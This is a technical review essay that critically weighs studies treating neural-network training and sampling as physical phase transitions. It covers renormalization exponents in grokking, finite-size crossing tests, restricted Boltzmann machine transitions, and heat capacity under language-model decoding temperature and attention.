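*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) uses the same proxy outside grokking, in language models trained on preferences between answers. It describes a peak in the variance of a logic score across five seeds as "critical fluctuations". It rightly warns that identical settings can produce opposite results near the peak. But the position of the peak is uncertain, because a variance estimated from five Gaussian samples has a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 30 samples, the interval is 0.63 to 1.8 times the estimate.

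### Putting neurons in a line and merging them

Renormalization is a method for finding critical exponents without measuring them directly. Physicists merge neighboring spins into blocks and work out how the couplings between blocks depend on the couplings between spins. Each round of merging multiplies small departures from the critical couplings by fixed factors, which determine the exponents.

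Hidden neurons have no neighbors, since swapping two of them changes nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore construct a line:

1. For each pair of neurons, compute the coupling J, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two neurons' squared norms. It is large when both neurons respond to the same training pairs and have similar output weights.
2. Give each neuron i a number vᵢ so that the sum of |Jᵢⱼ|(vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all pairs is as small as possible. The numbers must add up to 0 and their squares to 1, which rules out giving every neuron the same number. The solution is called the Fiedler vector, and it gives strongly coupled neurons similar numbers.
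3. Line up the neurons in order of these numbers.
4. Merge the first neuron with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members.
5. Record K₁ and K₂, the average strengths of the couplings between nearest and second-nearest neighbors, before and after merging.

They repeated this for 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay and fitted a linear map from the old K₁ and K₂ to the new ones. The map multiplies one direction by 1.571 and the other by −1.616. Chen and colleagues assign the first direction to weight decay, because changing it moves the couplings mostly in that direction, and the second to the epoch. Merging halves the length of the line, so they write the absolute value of each factor as 2 to the power y. This gives y_h = 0.6515 for weight decay and y_t = 0.6923 for the epoch.

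Standard scaling theory for a one-dimensional system then gives

α = 2 − 1/y_t, β = (1 − y_h)/y_t, γ = (2y_h − 1)/y_t, ν = 1/y_t, δ = y_h/(1 − y_h).

Here β is an exponent, not the inverse temperature. For comparison, Chen and colleagues measured each exponent directly. They set the center of the transition at epoch 145, where average test accuracy rises fastest, and measured distance from it as t = (epoch − 145)/145.

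| Exponent | What it describes | Epochs in the direct fit | Direct | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | growth of the loss variance before the center, as \|t\|^(−α) | 107–133 | 0.549 | 0.556 | 1.2% |
| β | change in average S after the center, as \|t\|^β | 180–256 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 8.3% |
| γ | fall in the variance of S after the center, as \|t\|^(−γ) | 153–171 | 0.480 | 0.438 | 9.7% |
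| ν | narrowing of the transition as the modulus p grows, as p^(−1/ν) | separate runs at seven moduli | 1.400 | 1.444 | 3.1% |
| δ | change in average S with weight decay, as the 1/δ power | 145 | 2.001 | 1.870 | 7.0% |

### Five predictions from almost one number

The five predictions come from only two fitted numbers, y_t and y_h, which are nearly equal. The diagonal entries of the fitted map almost cancel, so its two factors must have nearly the same size and opposite signs. Setting both y_t and y_h to ⅔ in the formulas gives ½ for α, β and γ, 1.5 for ν and 2 for δ. These values are within 10% of the direct measurements, so using ⅔ for both works about as well as the renormalization calculation.

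The fit also depends on very few of the 65 configurations. Chen and colleagues weight each one by its distance from the center, using a Gaussian with a width of 2.833 in epochs and 0.410 in weight decay. Both widths are smaller than the spacing between configurations, which is 5 epochs and 1 unit of weight decay. The central configuration has weight 1, its neighbors in epoch have 0.21 each, and its neighbors in weight decay have 0.05 each. The weights sum to 1.571 and their squares to 1.094, so the effective number of points, the square of the first sum divided by the second, is about 2.25.

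Each of the two fitted equations has three coefficients. Including the other points keeps the coefficients defined, but the configurations that determine their values have very little weight. A close fit near the center is almost guaranteed. The fit would be more convincing if the factors stayed the same with a wider window or other seeds.

One fitted coefficient looks wrong. It implies that strengthening the couplings between nearest neighbors, with K₂ fixed, weakens the couplings between neighboring blocks, even though one of the four couplings that make up each block coupling is between nearest neighbors. This is probably because K₁ and K₂ rise and fall together in the data, so the regression cannot separate their effects. As Chen and colleagues point out, the measured points lie along the weight-decay direction. That leaves little data to determine the factor for the epoch. They attribute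 the negative sign of that factor to the simplified map, but they still use its size to obtain y_t, which enters four of the five formulas.

Weight decay and the epoch may not be independent controls. If Kataria's power law held for this network, lowering the weight decay from 15 to 14 would delay the transition by about 6 epochs. At epoch 145, a network trained with a weight decay of 14 would then look much like one trained with 15 but observed slightly earlier. This would explain why the points lie along one line.

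The sorted line of neurons only weakly resembles a physical chain, since the nearest 2.5% of pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest 2.5%. The control is a random order, in which the couplings show no trend with distance, but the sorting is designed to create such a trend. A better control would be to shuffle the couplings among the pairs and then sort again. The scaling relation that fixes ν also assumes short-range interactions, but a one-dimensional chain of spins with such interactions has no phase transition above zero temperature.

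### What the fitting windows decide

The variance of S peaks at epoch 118, not at the center. This does not rule out a critical point, because different quantities can peak at different places in a finite system, but it makes γ depend heavily on the choice of center. With distance measured from the center, an exponent of 0.48 corresponds to a fall in variance by a factor of 1.76 between epochs 153 and 171. If distance is measured from epoch 118 instead, the same fall gives an exponent of about 1.4.

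The fit for β starts at epoch 180, when nearly every run has already reached 99% test accuracy. It therefore describes how the weights settle after the network has learned to generalize, although β is supposed to describe the onset of order. An ordinary exponential approach to a final value would look similar. With a time constant of 60 epochs, its average slope on logarithmic axes between epochs 180 and 256 is 0.56. That time constant is plausible because weight decay alone would shrink S with a time constant of 33 epochs.

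Fits closer to the center would distinguish the two explanations. For an exponential approach, or any other smooth curve that is not flat at epoch 145, the exponent rises toward 1 as the window narrows around the center. At a critical point, it stays near ½ until the system's finite size smooths the transition. The same test applies to δ. The critical weight decay of 15 is just the setting used in the main runs, and a smooth response to small changes around it would give δ = 1.

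The windows for α, β and γ are also short. In each, the largest distance from the center is only about 3.2 times the smallest, or half an order of magnitude. Many smooth curves look like power laws over such a short range. The published exponents also have no error bars.

The direct exponents do pass one test that does not involve the line of neurons. Scaling theory requires α + 2β + γ to equal 2, and the measured sum is 2.119. It also requires β(δ − 1) to equal γ, and the measured values are 0.546 and 0.480. With the dimension set to 1, it requires ν to equal 2 − α, and the measured values are 1.400 and 1.451. These results give some support to a scaling description, but three of the five exponents could change with their windows.

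### Narrower transitions at larger moduli

The best evidence for scaling comes from separate runs in which Chen and colleagues changed the modulus p and kept the number of hidden units at 500. For each run they recorded the epoch at which test accuracy first reached 50%. The standard deviation of this epoch, divided by its mean, fell in proportion to p^(−0.71). Doubling the modulus therefore reduced the relative spread by about 40%.

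They then tried to fit the accuracy curves for all seven moduli onto a single curve, using 350 runs. They measured time relative to the average transition at each modulus and stretched the time axis by p^(1/ν). This works only if the curves differ in width but not in shape. With the predicted ν of 1.444, the curves lay close together. The best-fitting ν was 1.50 for the accuracy curves and 1.39 for the distribution of transition times.

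This result is much harder to dismiss than the fit to 65 configurations, because it uses many independent runs and the same exponent describes two aspects of them. But a transition can narrow as a power of the size without being critical. The relative spread in its timing falls as p^(−0.5) if the timing depends on an average over p independent parts, and as p^(−1) if it depends on an average over p² independent pairs. The measured power lies between the two. Comparing ν with the renormalization result requires the assumption, stated by Chen and colleagues, that enlarging the modulus and merging neurons obey the same scaling.

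Chen and colleagues intend the thermodynamic terms as operational definitions. The collapse shows that the relative timing of grokking scales with the modulus, but not that the epoch is a temperature or that the variance of the loss is a heat capacity.

### A test against a smooth crossover

A curve can be steep without a phase transition. If the steepness stops increasing as the system grows, physicists call the change a smooth crossover. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that could reject a phase transition in favor of a smooth crossover.

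They trained a small transformer on modular addition, again using the modulus as the size. The control parameter was the fraction of pairs used for training, and they measured each run over its last 40 checkpoints. Measuring at the end largely avoids the problem of timing, except for runs that would have grokked after the 40,000-step limit. The 50 seeds at each setting shared a data split, so the variance reflects only the starting weights and the course of training. A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, and a second covered six primes from 149 to 397 at closely spaced fractions.

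The order parameter describes the network's internal activity on held-out pairs. Bi and colleagues find the directions in which the activity varies most, divide the variance along the top five by the variance along all the others, and take the logarithm. The resulting number, m, rises when a few directions come to dominate. For each setting they computed the Binder-like ratio

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

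where the averages run over seeds. At the critical point of a magnet, the magnetization has a distribution of the same shape at every size, so curves of U for different sizes cross there. In the first sweep the curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, with a spread of 0.057. In the second they crossed near 0.418, with a spread of 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with size.

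The crossings are harder to interpret than those in a magnet, because U depends on where m is zero. For a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, U is 0.59 if the mean is 2, 0.43 if the mean is 1 and 0 if the mean is 0. A magnet has a natural zero, but here m is zero when the top five directions carry half the variance. Bi and colleagues found similar crossings with three directions instead of five, and a weaker separation with ten.

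To test for a crossover, they fitted two curves to the peak variance of m as the modulus p grows. One is a power law, which grows without limit, and the other levels off as 1 − exp(−bp). They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits and penalizes extra parameters; lower is better. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. With one peak per prime, a difference of 16.8 means the leveling curve had about 16 times as much squared error as the power law.

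The difference is large, but it is evidence against only one kind of crossover. The leveling curve never rises faster than in proportion to p, so it would fit badly if the variance rose faster than that at first and leveled off later. Bi and colleagues call the comparison simple and say it does not exhaust the possibilities. The largest prime is also only 7.5 times the smallest.

The growth also differs from that of a susceptibility in the usual sense. The variance of a magnet's magnetization per spin doesn't grow with the magnet's size, so its susceptibility grows only because physicists multiply that variance by the number of spins. Bi and colleagues multiply by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so the growth must come from the variance of m itself. That variance can grow because m is a logarithm with no upper limit.

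The paper leaves open whether the transition is continuous or first-order, which is reasonable because the evidence is mixed. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps and both phases can coexist, so the minimum of U should become negative in large systems. Its value extrapolated to infinite size was 0.001 ± 0.157 in the first sweep but −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second. Yet m had a single peak across seeds, not the two groups that coexistence would produce. A single unusual run can also make U negative. For example, if 49 runs have m = 1 and one has m = 4, U is −0.20.

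Bi and colleagues also tried to measure critical exponents but decided not to rely on them. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which pair of sizes they compared. This range includes Chen and colleagues' value of 0.71 but is too wide to confirm it.

### The first-order theory

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) analyzed almost the same network on the same kind of task and predicted a jump. They trained their networks with Langevin noise until equilibrium, so the ensemble is a Gibbs distribution by design. The transition occurs as the noise, the amount of data or the width changes, not as training proceeds.

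For modular addition, the theory follows how strongly a neuron's input weights oscillate at a given frequency around the circle of numbers. Let Φ be the square of this strength. Up to constants, the negative logarithm of its probability is the modulus times

Φ − gΦ² + cΦ³.

The first term comes from weight decay and holds Φ near zero. The second is the benefit of a frequency that helps predict the answer. The third comes from an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues add to keep the problem solvable. When g is small, the most probable value of Φ is zero. As the noise falls, g grows and a second minimum appears. When g² = 4c, this minimum is at Φ = 2/g and is as deep as the one at zero, so the most probable value jumps from zero to 2/g.

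As some neurons jump and pick up the frequency, the network's remaining error shrinks. This lowers g and removes the advantage of jumping for the others. Neurons that have jumped then coexist with neurons that haven't over a range of noise levels, and Rubin and colleagues compare this to water droplets in vapor. In their calculation for a modulus of 401, coexistence begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the remaining error falls by 30% over this range.

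For this task, Rubin and colleagues solved the equations of the theory and compared the results with published solutions. They tested the theory on a different task, against 200 networks trained to learn a cubic function. As they enlarged the system, the transition became sharper and the distribution of the weights approached the prediction. This is good evidence for a first-order transition in that model. It is weaker evidence about the delay in grokking, because the theory replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which they acknowledge removes the gap between training and test error.

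The theory describes equilibrium at different noise levels, while the exponents of Chen and colleagues describe a noiseless run over time, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But α, β and γ have their usual meaning only at a continuous transition. If S changes over time only because the network relaxes from one state to another, the apparent exponents need not describe a critical point.

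In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) also explain grokking as a first-order transition. They trained linear networks with 170 weights, in which weight decay creates separate minima. A network with random initial weights learned both features of the data in about 10 epochs. One that started in a minimum where only one feature was learned stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before batch noise drove it out. The waiting times followed an Arrhenius law.

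This shows that trapping can cause long delays, and that the outcome can depend on a network's history. But Chen and colleagues' runs grokked without batch noise, so escape driven by noise cannot be the general explanation. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found no entropy barrier and proposed slow relaxation, as in a glass.

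### What would show universality

Testing universality requires measuring the same exponents in different networks, but researchers do not yet agree on what counts as a network's size. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses the number of parameters and looks for a power law in the time to grok as weight decay approaches a critical value. The paper describes this test as underpowered because it has only three weight decays at each of three model sizes.

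Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, also uses the number of parameters, but measures avalanches. He places the parameters on an artificial graph and lets large gradients spill over to neighboring parameters. The size of the largest avalanche grew as the 0.90 power of the number of parameters before the transition and as the 1.20 power after it. The method should give an exponent near 1 because a tenth of all parameters always start above the threshold for spilling over. The departures from 1 are more interesting, but the task has only four examples, used for both training and testing, so it cannot show delayed generalization. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to addition modulo 59 and finds an exponent of 1.02, averaged over the periods before and after the transition.

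| Study | Size | What changes | Measured quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | modulus | epoch, weight decay | squared weight norm, loss, timing | five exponents |
| Bi and colleagues | modulus | fraction of pairs used for training | concentration of internal activity | crossings, no reliable exponents |
| Rubin and colleagues | modulus, width and noise scaled together | noise | strength of useful features | a jump |
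| *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* | number of parameters | weight decay | time to grok | too few settings for a collapse |
| Wang | number of parameters | epoch | size of gradient cascades | exponent rises from 0.90 to 1.20 |

None of these exponents can be used to confirm another, because they measure different things. Two studies both use the symbol ν, but it describes how a transition narrows with the modulus in one and how a waiting time grows near a critical weight decay in the other.

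The simplest test of universality would repeat the measurements of Chen and colleagues with 250 and 1,000 hidden units, then with another activation function, another optimizer and a transformer. The researchers would have to choose the fitting windows in advance, for example as multiples of the epoch at which test accuracy rises fastest, and report the uncertainty from independent sets of seeds. Changing the network should move the transition to a different epoch, but if the transition is universal, the exponents α, β, γ, ν and δ should stay the same, as should the shape of the collapsed curve after its axes are rescaled. The errors would need to be small enough to distinguish the measured exponents from those that an ordinary smooth curve would give. A task with a different symmetry, or one in which the neurons interact over a different range, could have different exponents without violating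 universality, so the first comparisons should use only modular addition.

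## Networks whose states or outputs follow a Boltzmann distribution

The grokking studies compared networks with different weights. Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and study fluctuations in the states of a network's units, the earlier token that an attention head selects, or the text that a language model generates. These variables often follow a Gibbs distribution by design, and researchers know its temperature without having to infer it from gradient noise, but training changes the distribution's energy function.

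Even a single two-level unit of the kind described earlier can show a peak in heat capacity during training. If training widens its energy gap from 1 to 10 at T = 1, the heat capacity rises from 0.20 to a peak of 0.44 at a gap of about 2.4, then falls to 0.005. These are true heat capacities, but the peak cannot mark a phase transition because a single unit cannot undergo one. A peak during training is evidence of a transition only if it is sharper in larger systems.

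### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which represent data such as pixels, and a layer of hidden units. Every unit is either 0 or 1. Visible units connect only to hidden units, and the energy of a joint state is

E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢWᵢₐhₐ − Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cₐhₐ,

where W contains the weights, and the biases b and c make individual units more or less likely to be on. The machine assigns each state the probability exp(−E)/Z, which is a Gibbs distribution at T = 1.

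Training adjusts the weights until the visible states that the machine generates resemble the data. Each weight changes in proportion to

⟨vᵢhₐ⟩_data − ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩_model.

For the first average, the visible units are set to training examples, and for the second the machine runs freely. Calculating the second average exactly requires summing over too many states, so programs usually estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, repeatedly updating the units at random.

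Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, found that such machines learn through a series of phase transitions. They split the weight matrix into patterns, or modes, each with a singular value w that measures its strength. While the weights are small, the units are nearly independent, and the modes grow exponentially along the directions in which the data vary most, with the fastest growth along the direction of largest variance.

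The first transition comes from feedback between the layers. A unit that is on half the time has a variance of ¼. A fluctuation in the visible layer passes through the mode to the hidden layer and back, which multiplies it by w² × ¼ × ¼, or w²/16. Adding up all the round trips gives the susceptibility of the visible pattern,

χ = ¼/(1 − w²/16) = 4/(16 − w²).

It starts at 0.25, the variance of one independent unit, and rises to 0.57 at w = 3 and 5.1 at w = 3.9. It diverges at w = 4, and beyond that the generated states split into two clusters. Bachtis and colleagues also derive the threshold w = 4, by showing that a machine with one dominant mode is equivalent to a standard model of a magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. The magnet's inverse temperature is w²/16, and the magnet becomes magnetized when this equals 1.

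Biases should raise the critical value, because a unit that is mostly off varies less. If the visible units are on 18% of the time and the hidden units half the time, the feedback argument gives 5.2 instead of 4. Bachtis and colleagues used critical values of 4 for photographs of faces (CelebA), 4.45 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 5.25 for human genome data. They fitted the critical value for MNIST, but with that one adjustment the formula also matched the height of the susceptibility curve.

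Further modes follow in turn. Suppose the data have little noise, and three quarters of the units carry one distinction between examples while the remaining quarter carries another. In a large machine, the second transition takes about three times as long to occur as the first, and splits two clusters into four. On MNIST, Bachtis and colleagues measured the susceptibilities of the first ten modes separately. Each susceptibility rose sharply when its mode's singular value came near 4, though the critical point differed slightly between modes.

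### Checks on the first transition

To see whether the transition sharpens with size, Bachtis and colleagues trained machines on the same images at several resolutions. They defined size as the square root of the product of the numbers of visible and hidden units. For the magnet, theory predicts that the susceptibility peak grows in height as the square root of the size and narrows by the same factor. Rescaling the measured curves this way brought them together near the transition on all three data sets, most closely for the largest MNIST machines.

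As predicted, Monte Carlo sampling also took longer to become independent of its starting state near the transition. Beyond the transition, a machine trained on faces showed the predicted hysteresis, meaning that its state depended on the direction in which it was pushed as it moved along the learned pattern and back.

This evidence for a phase transition is much stronger than the evidence in grokking. The variance across generated states is a real susceptibility here, because the states follow a Gibbs distribution if the sampling runs long enough, and the exponents came from theory rather than a fit. There is also limited evidence of universality, since changing the data moved the critical point but left the scaling intact. However, all the machines had the same architecture, and the size test covered only the first transition. The theory also assumes that the modes follow the directions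 of greatest variance in the data, but they did so only for a while on the genome data.

The temperature in this analogy describes the distribution the machine generates, not the noise in training. In the theory, a higher learning rate makes w reach 4 sooner but does not change the critical value.

### Entropy, free energy and work in a ten-unit machine

For a very small machine, all the sums can be computed exactly. *Entropy, Free Energy, and Work of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Oh, Baggag and Nha, 2020) used a machine with four visible and six hidden units, which has 1,024 joint states. The training data were the six 2 × 2 images made only of horizontal bars or vertical stripes, including the blank and full images.

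The entropy S and the divergence between the data and the generated images leveled off during training, but the free energy F and the average energy U were still falling after 10,000 epochs. Oh and colleagues conclude that entropy may be a good indicator of training progress and that free energy and average energy may not be.

F is a poor indicator because of how the energy function is defined. When every unit is off, the energy is zero and the probability is 1/Z, so F = −log Z is the logarithm of that state's probability. A falling F means that this state is becoming less probable, whatever happens to the rest of the distribution. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" for a hidden unit, and adjusting the weights and biases to match, shifts F and U by the same amount without changing the generated images. Such relabeling does not change the entropy, but entropy cannot show whether the machine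 has learned the right images, because six wrong images with equal probabilities have the same entropy, log 6, as six right ones.

Oh and colleagues also measured how strongly the two layers depend on each other by adding the layers' entropies and subtracting the entropy of the whole machine. This quantity, which is zero when the layers are independent, grew during training and then leveled off.

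Their definition of work follows physics closely. They simulate a state that moves at random while the parameters follow the path taken in training. At each update, the work is the change in the energy of the current state caused by the new parameters. If the parameters change infinitely slowly, the total work equals the change in free energy, ΔF. At any speed, the Jarzynski equality holds:

⟨exp(−W)⟩ = exp(−ΔF),

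where the average runs over many simulated paths.

For example, take one unit with energy −bh, where h is 0 or 1, and raise b suddenly from 0 to 2. The unit is on half the time when b is 0, so the work W is −2 or 0 with equal probability, and its average is −1. The free energy change ΔF is −1.43. The average of exp(−W) is 4.19, which equals exp(−ΔF). The average work exceeds ΔF by 0.43 because b changes suddenly.

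The equality is a theorem for a simulation of this kind that starts from the Gibbs distribution, so checking it tests whether the simulation has enough paths, not whether training is thermodynamic. The work is also unrelated to the electricity that training uses.

### Decoding temperature and negative heat capacity

A language model gives every possible next token a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities,

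pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

The user sets the decoding temperature T. Near T = 0 the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and at very high T it picks almost uniformly. For a single token, the sampling distribution is exactly a Gibbs distribution with energy −zᵢ, where zᵢ is the score of token i.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) defines the energy of a whole text as minus the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, and the heat capacity as the slope of the average energy against T. The distribution over whole texts is not Gibbs except at T = 1. In a Gibbs distribution, the relative probability of two complete texts would depend only on their energies and T. A language model instead samples one token at a time, without taking account of how probable the possible continuations are.

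This can make the heat capacity negative. Suppose a text starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, the next token is equally likely to be any of 100 words, while after B it is always the same word. Each text that starts with A has an energy of 5.12, and the one that starts with B has an energy of 0.92. Near T = 0 the model always picks A, so the average energy is 5.12. At T = 1 it picks B 40% of the time, and the average falls to 3.44. A Gibbs distribution over whole texts would favor B at low temperature.

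The variance formula also fails. In this example, the slope of the average energy with respect to T is −0.41 at T = 1, whereas Var(E)/T² is 4.23. The texts at T = 1 follow exactly the distribution that defines their energy, but the two values differ because changing T does not reweight whole texts by energy.

Arnold and colleagues measured the heat capacity C of the language model Pythia-70M on one prompt, generating 20,480 ten-token continuations at each temperature T. They also measured how easily an ideal classifier could tell texts generated just below a given temperature from texts generated just above it. This measure peaked near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5, close to extremes of the heat capacity, which was negative at some low temperatures. The agreement is only weak confirmation because the two measures are closely related. How much a Gibbs distribution changes in response to a small change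 in T depends on C/T².

They describe three regimes: frozen, coherent and disordered. But they prefer to call the change near 0.5 a "crossover" rather than a phase transition. A simple model that picked each word by its overall frequency, regardless of the previous word, had a similar peak, so the peak does not require tokens to act collectively.

A near tie between two tokens could explain the change near a temperature of 0.02. The heat capacity of a two-level system peaks where the gap is 2.4 times the temperature. Here that gap is 0.048, which corresponds to two tokens whose probabilities differ by about 5%. If the slightly less likely token leads to more predictable text, the heat capacity is negative there, as in the example with A and B. A near tie would also fit the finding that the temperatures of these changes depended strongly on the prompt.

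### Output changes during training

Arnold and colleagues applied the same dissimilarity measure to successive checkpoints of a Pythia model, saved every 1,000 training steps (which they call epochs). They generated text from 20 web passages and seven very short prompts, and compared changes in that text with changes in the distribution of the weights. This part of the study did not involve heat capacity.

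The output changed fastest at the start of training. When Arnold and colleagues compared groups of six checkpoints, the change also peaked near step 80,000 for both sets of prompts, at about the time the weights in one layer changed quickly. When they compared single checkpoints, the short prompts gave sharper peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each of these peaks, the output changed at one checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been, so they do not count the peaks as transitions between lasting phases. They leave open whether these outlier checkpoints are related to the changes in the weights.

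The method can find changes that nobody thought to look for, but it does not identify their cause. When the prompt was just a number, the output of every Pythia model changed abruptly between the prompts "2020" and "2021", probably because the tokenizer represents 2020 as one token and 2021 as two.

### An energy built from token vectors

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, use a different energy. A language model represents each token as a vector t, and they compare these vectors to interacting spins. For a text of L tokens, the energy is

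E = −(1/L) Σ Σ t_σ·t_τ,

where both sums run over all the tokens. Their printed formula has no minus sign, but the double sum is the squared length of the total vector and so cannot be negative, whereas they report energies up to about −4.

They generated 1,024 tokens at each temperature with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all six, the energy rose to about the same maximum near T = 1.2, where the text turned into nonsense. Above that temperature, the energy stayed high in the models with 7 billion parameters or more. In the three smaller models it fell again, so their heat capacity was negative there.

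Sun and Haghighat take low energy as a sign that the model perceives the text as meaningful. They conclude that small models cannot recognize that they are producing nonsense and that this ability emerges at about 7 billion parameters. The energy cannot support this conclusion if t is the fixed vector the model looks up for each token, as their definition implies. Shuffling the words of a text would then not change its energy, and repeating one word would make the energy very low.

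The negative heat capacity has a simpler possible explanation. At very high T, the model picks tokens uniformly from its vocabulary, and the average energy is

E = −⟨|t|²⟩ − (L − 1)|⟨t⟩|²,

where the averages run over the vocabulary. With 1,024 tokens, even a small average vector ⟨t⟩ lowers the energy considerably. The high-temperature energy therefore depends on the table of token vectors, not on whether the model recognizes nonsense. Smaller models often use one table both to read tokens and to predict them, while larger ones use two. A difference of that kind could separate the small models from the large ones.

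Sun and Haghighat's estimate of an "internal dimension" also depends on this energy. They fit a power law to the energy below T = 1.2 and convert its exponent into a dimension with a formula for a system of spins with very many components. The results range from 5.9 to 7.3. A different energy could give a different exponent, and the formula applies only if text generation belongs to the same universality class as the spins, which they state as a conjecture.

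The change from readable text to nonsense can be seen without calculating an energy, but it need not be a phase transition. Suppose a model is choosing between one sensible token and 100,000 unlikely ones, each with a score 13.8 lower. The unlikely tokens have a combined probability of 9% at T = 1, 50% at T = 1.2 and 91% at T = 1.5. The change is fairly sharp because there are so many unlikely tokens, even though the model is choosing only one token.

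### The exact identity for attention

An attention head compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each token that it can read. The dot product of the two is a score zⱼ, and the head gives token j the weight

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ/√d)/Σ exp(zᵣ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. This function, called softmax, is a Gibbs distribution with energy −zⱼ and T = √d. Like any Gibbs distribution, it minimizes U − TS. A short proof in *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) shows that the free energy of any other set of weights is higher by T times its divergence from the softmax weights.

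The identity is exact for any scores, including those of an untrained network, so it is not evidence that training is thermodynamic. Kim (2026), in *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax*, describes T as a parameter of the formula, "not a claim of coupling to a physical heat bath". Kim also shows that the attention weights alone do not determine the thermodynamics, because the Tsallis and Rényi definitions of entropy can produce the same weights at different temperatures.

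If the attention rule changes, the attention weights may no longer follow a Gibbs distribution. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* considers heads that switch each connection fully on or off. Their attention weights include exact zeros, which a Gibbs distribution at a positive temperature cannot produce.

*The Thermodynamics of Attention* defines heat as the entropic cost of ordering attention and work as a gain in mutual information, and presents the result as an analogue of the first law of thermodynamics. Work in this sense differs from the quantity that Oh and colleagues calculated, which is a change in energy.

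### Attention specific heat as a control signal

Pandey (2026), in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay*, goes beyond the identity. He argues that heat capacity diverges at a phase transition and that grokking may be such a transition, so the heat capacity of attention should spike before a network generalizes. He defines this "specific heat" as

C_v = Var(z/√d),

and uses it to control weight decay during training.

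The formula uses the plain variance of the scores, whereas the heat capacity of the Gibbs distribution weights each score by its attention probability. For two tokens with scaled scores of 1 and 0, the plain variance is 0.25 and the heat capacity is 0.20. For scores of 10 and 0, the plain variance is 25 and the heat capacity is 0.005. As attention becomes more selective, the plain variance keeps growing while the heat capacity approaches zero. A peak in C_v therefore means that the spread of the scores rose and then fell.

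Pandey's optimizer, CvAdamW, works as follows:

1. Train with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.1 until training accuracy reaches 99%. Without this condition, the detector responded to random attention patterns at epoch 16.
2. At each epoch, measure C_v and the change since the previous epoch. Average the recent changes over about ten epochs, so that a single noisy batch does not trigger a response.
3. If the average exceeds a threshold, raise the weight decay in proportion to the excess. Otherwise, use 0.1.

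A later version compares each change in C_v with the running mean and standard deviation of earlier changes, and raises the weight decay only when the change is more than two standard deviations above the mean. It therefore needs no task-specific threshold.

Pandey describes the extra weight decay as heat. Weight decay shrinks the query and key weights and therefore the scores, which has the same effect on attention as raising T. But it adds no noise to the weights, so it is not heat in the sense of the SGD derivation. The ideal-gas study treated weight decay as a pressure, and Chen and colleagues treated it as an external field.

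All the experiments trained a two-layer transformer on the same task that Chen and colleagues used. In single runs limited to 4,000 epochs, the transformer did not grok with ordinary AdamW but grokked at epoch 2,802 with the first version of CvAdamW. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 in one step at the detected peak led to grokking at about epoch 3,330. Pandey then compared two forms of the later version with AdamW on ten seeds, for up to 7,000 epochs.

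| Optimizer | Mean grokking epoch | Seeds faster than AdamW | Seeds that grokked by epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4,313 | – | 3 |
| CvAdamW, statistics from memorization onward | 4,056 | 8 | 4 |
| CvAdamW, statistics from the first epoch | 4,333 | 5 | 4 |

The better form was on average 257 epochs (6.0%) faster. The median gain was 166 epochs, and two seeds account for 70% of the total gain. Whether the improvement is significant depends on the statistical test, with Pandey reporting p-values of 0.049, 0.060 and 0.109. The other form gave no improvement on average, so the result also depends on a detail of the detector.

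The main missing control is a run with constant, higher weight decay. If Kataria's power law held for this network, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 would cut the time to grokking to roughly a quarter, a far larger reduction than the detector gave. Applying the same extra weight decay at random times would test whether the timing matters. Pandey lists controls on the weight-decay schedule as future work, along with comparisons between C_v and simpler signals such as the size of the weights.

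The measurements are weak evidence that the peak marks a phase transition. C_v peaked before grokking in all ten AdamW runs, but on average 2,400 epochs before, which was more than half the wait for grokking. The epoch of the peak was uncorrelated with the epoch of grokking (correlation −0.10), and in the shorter run C_v peaked but the network did not grok within the limit. Pandey concludes that the peak can trigger an intervention but cannot predict when a network will generalize.

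The same peak could appear without a transition if the weights grow while the network memorizes and weight decay then shrinks them. The scores are products of queries and keys, so their variance scales with the fourth power of the size of the query and key weights, and shrinking those weights by 1% lowers C_v by about 4%. Repeating the runs at several moduli, and measuring the true heat capacity and the size of the weights as well as the plain variance, would show whether the peak sharpens as the task grows.
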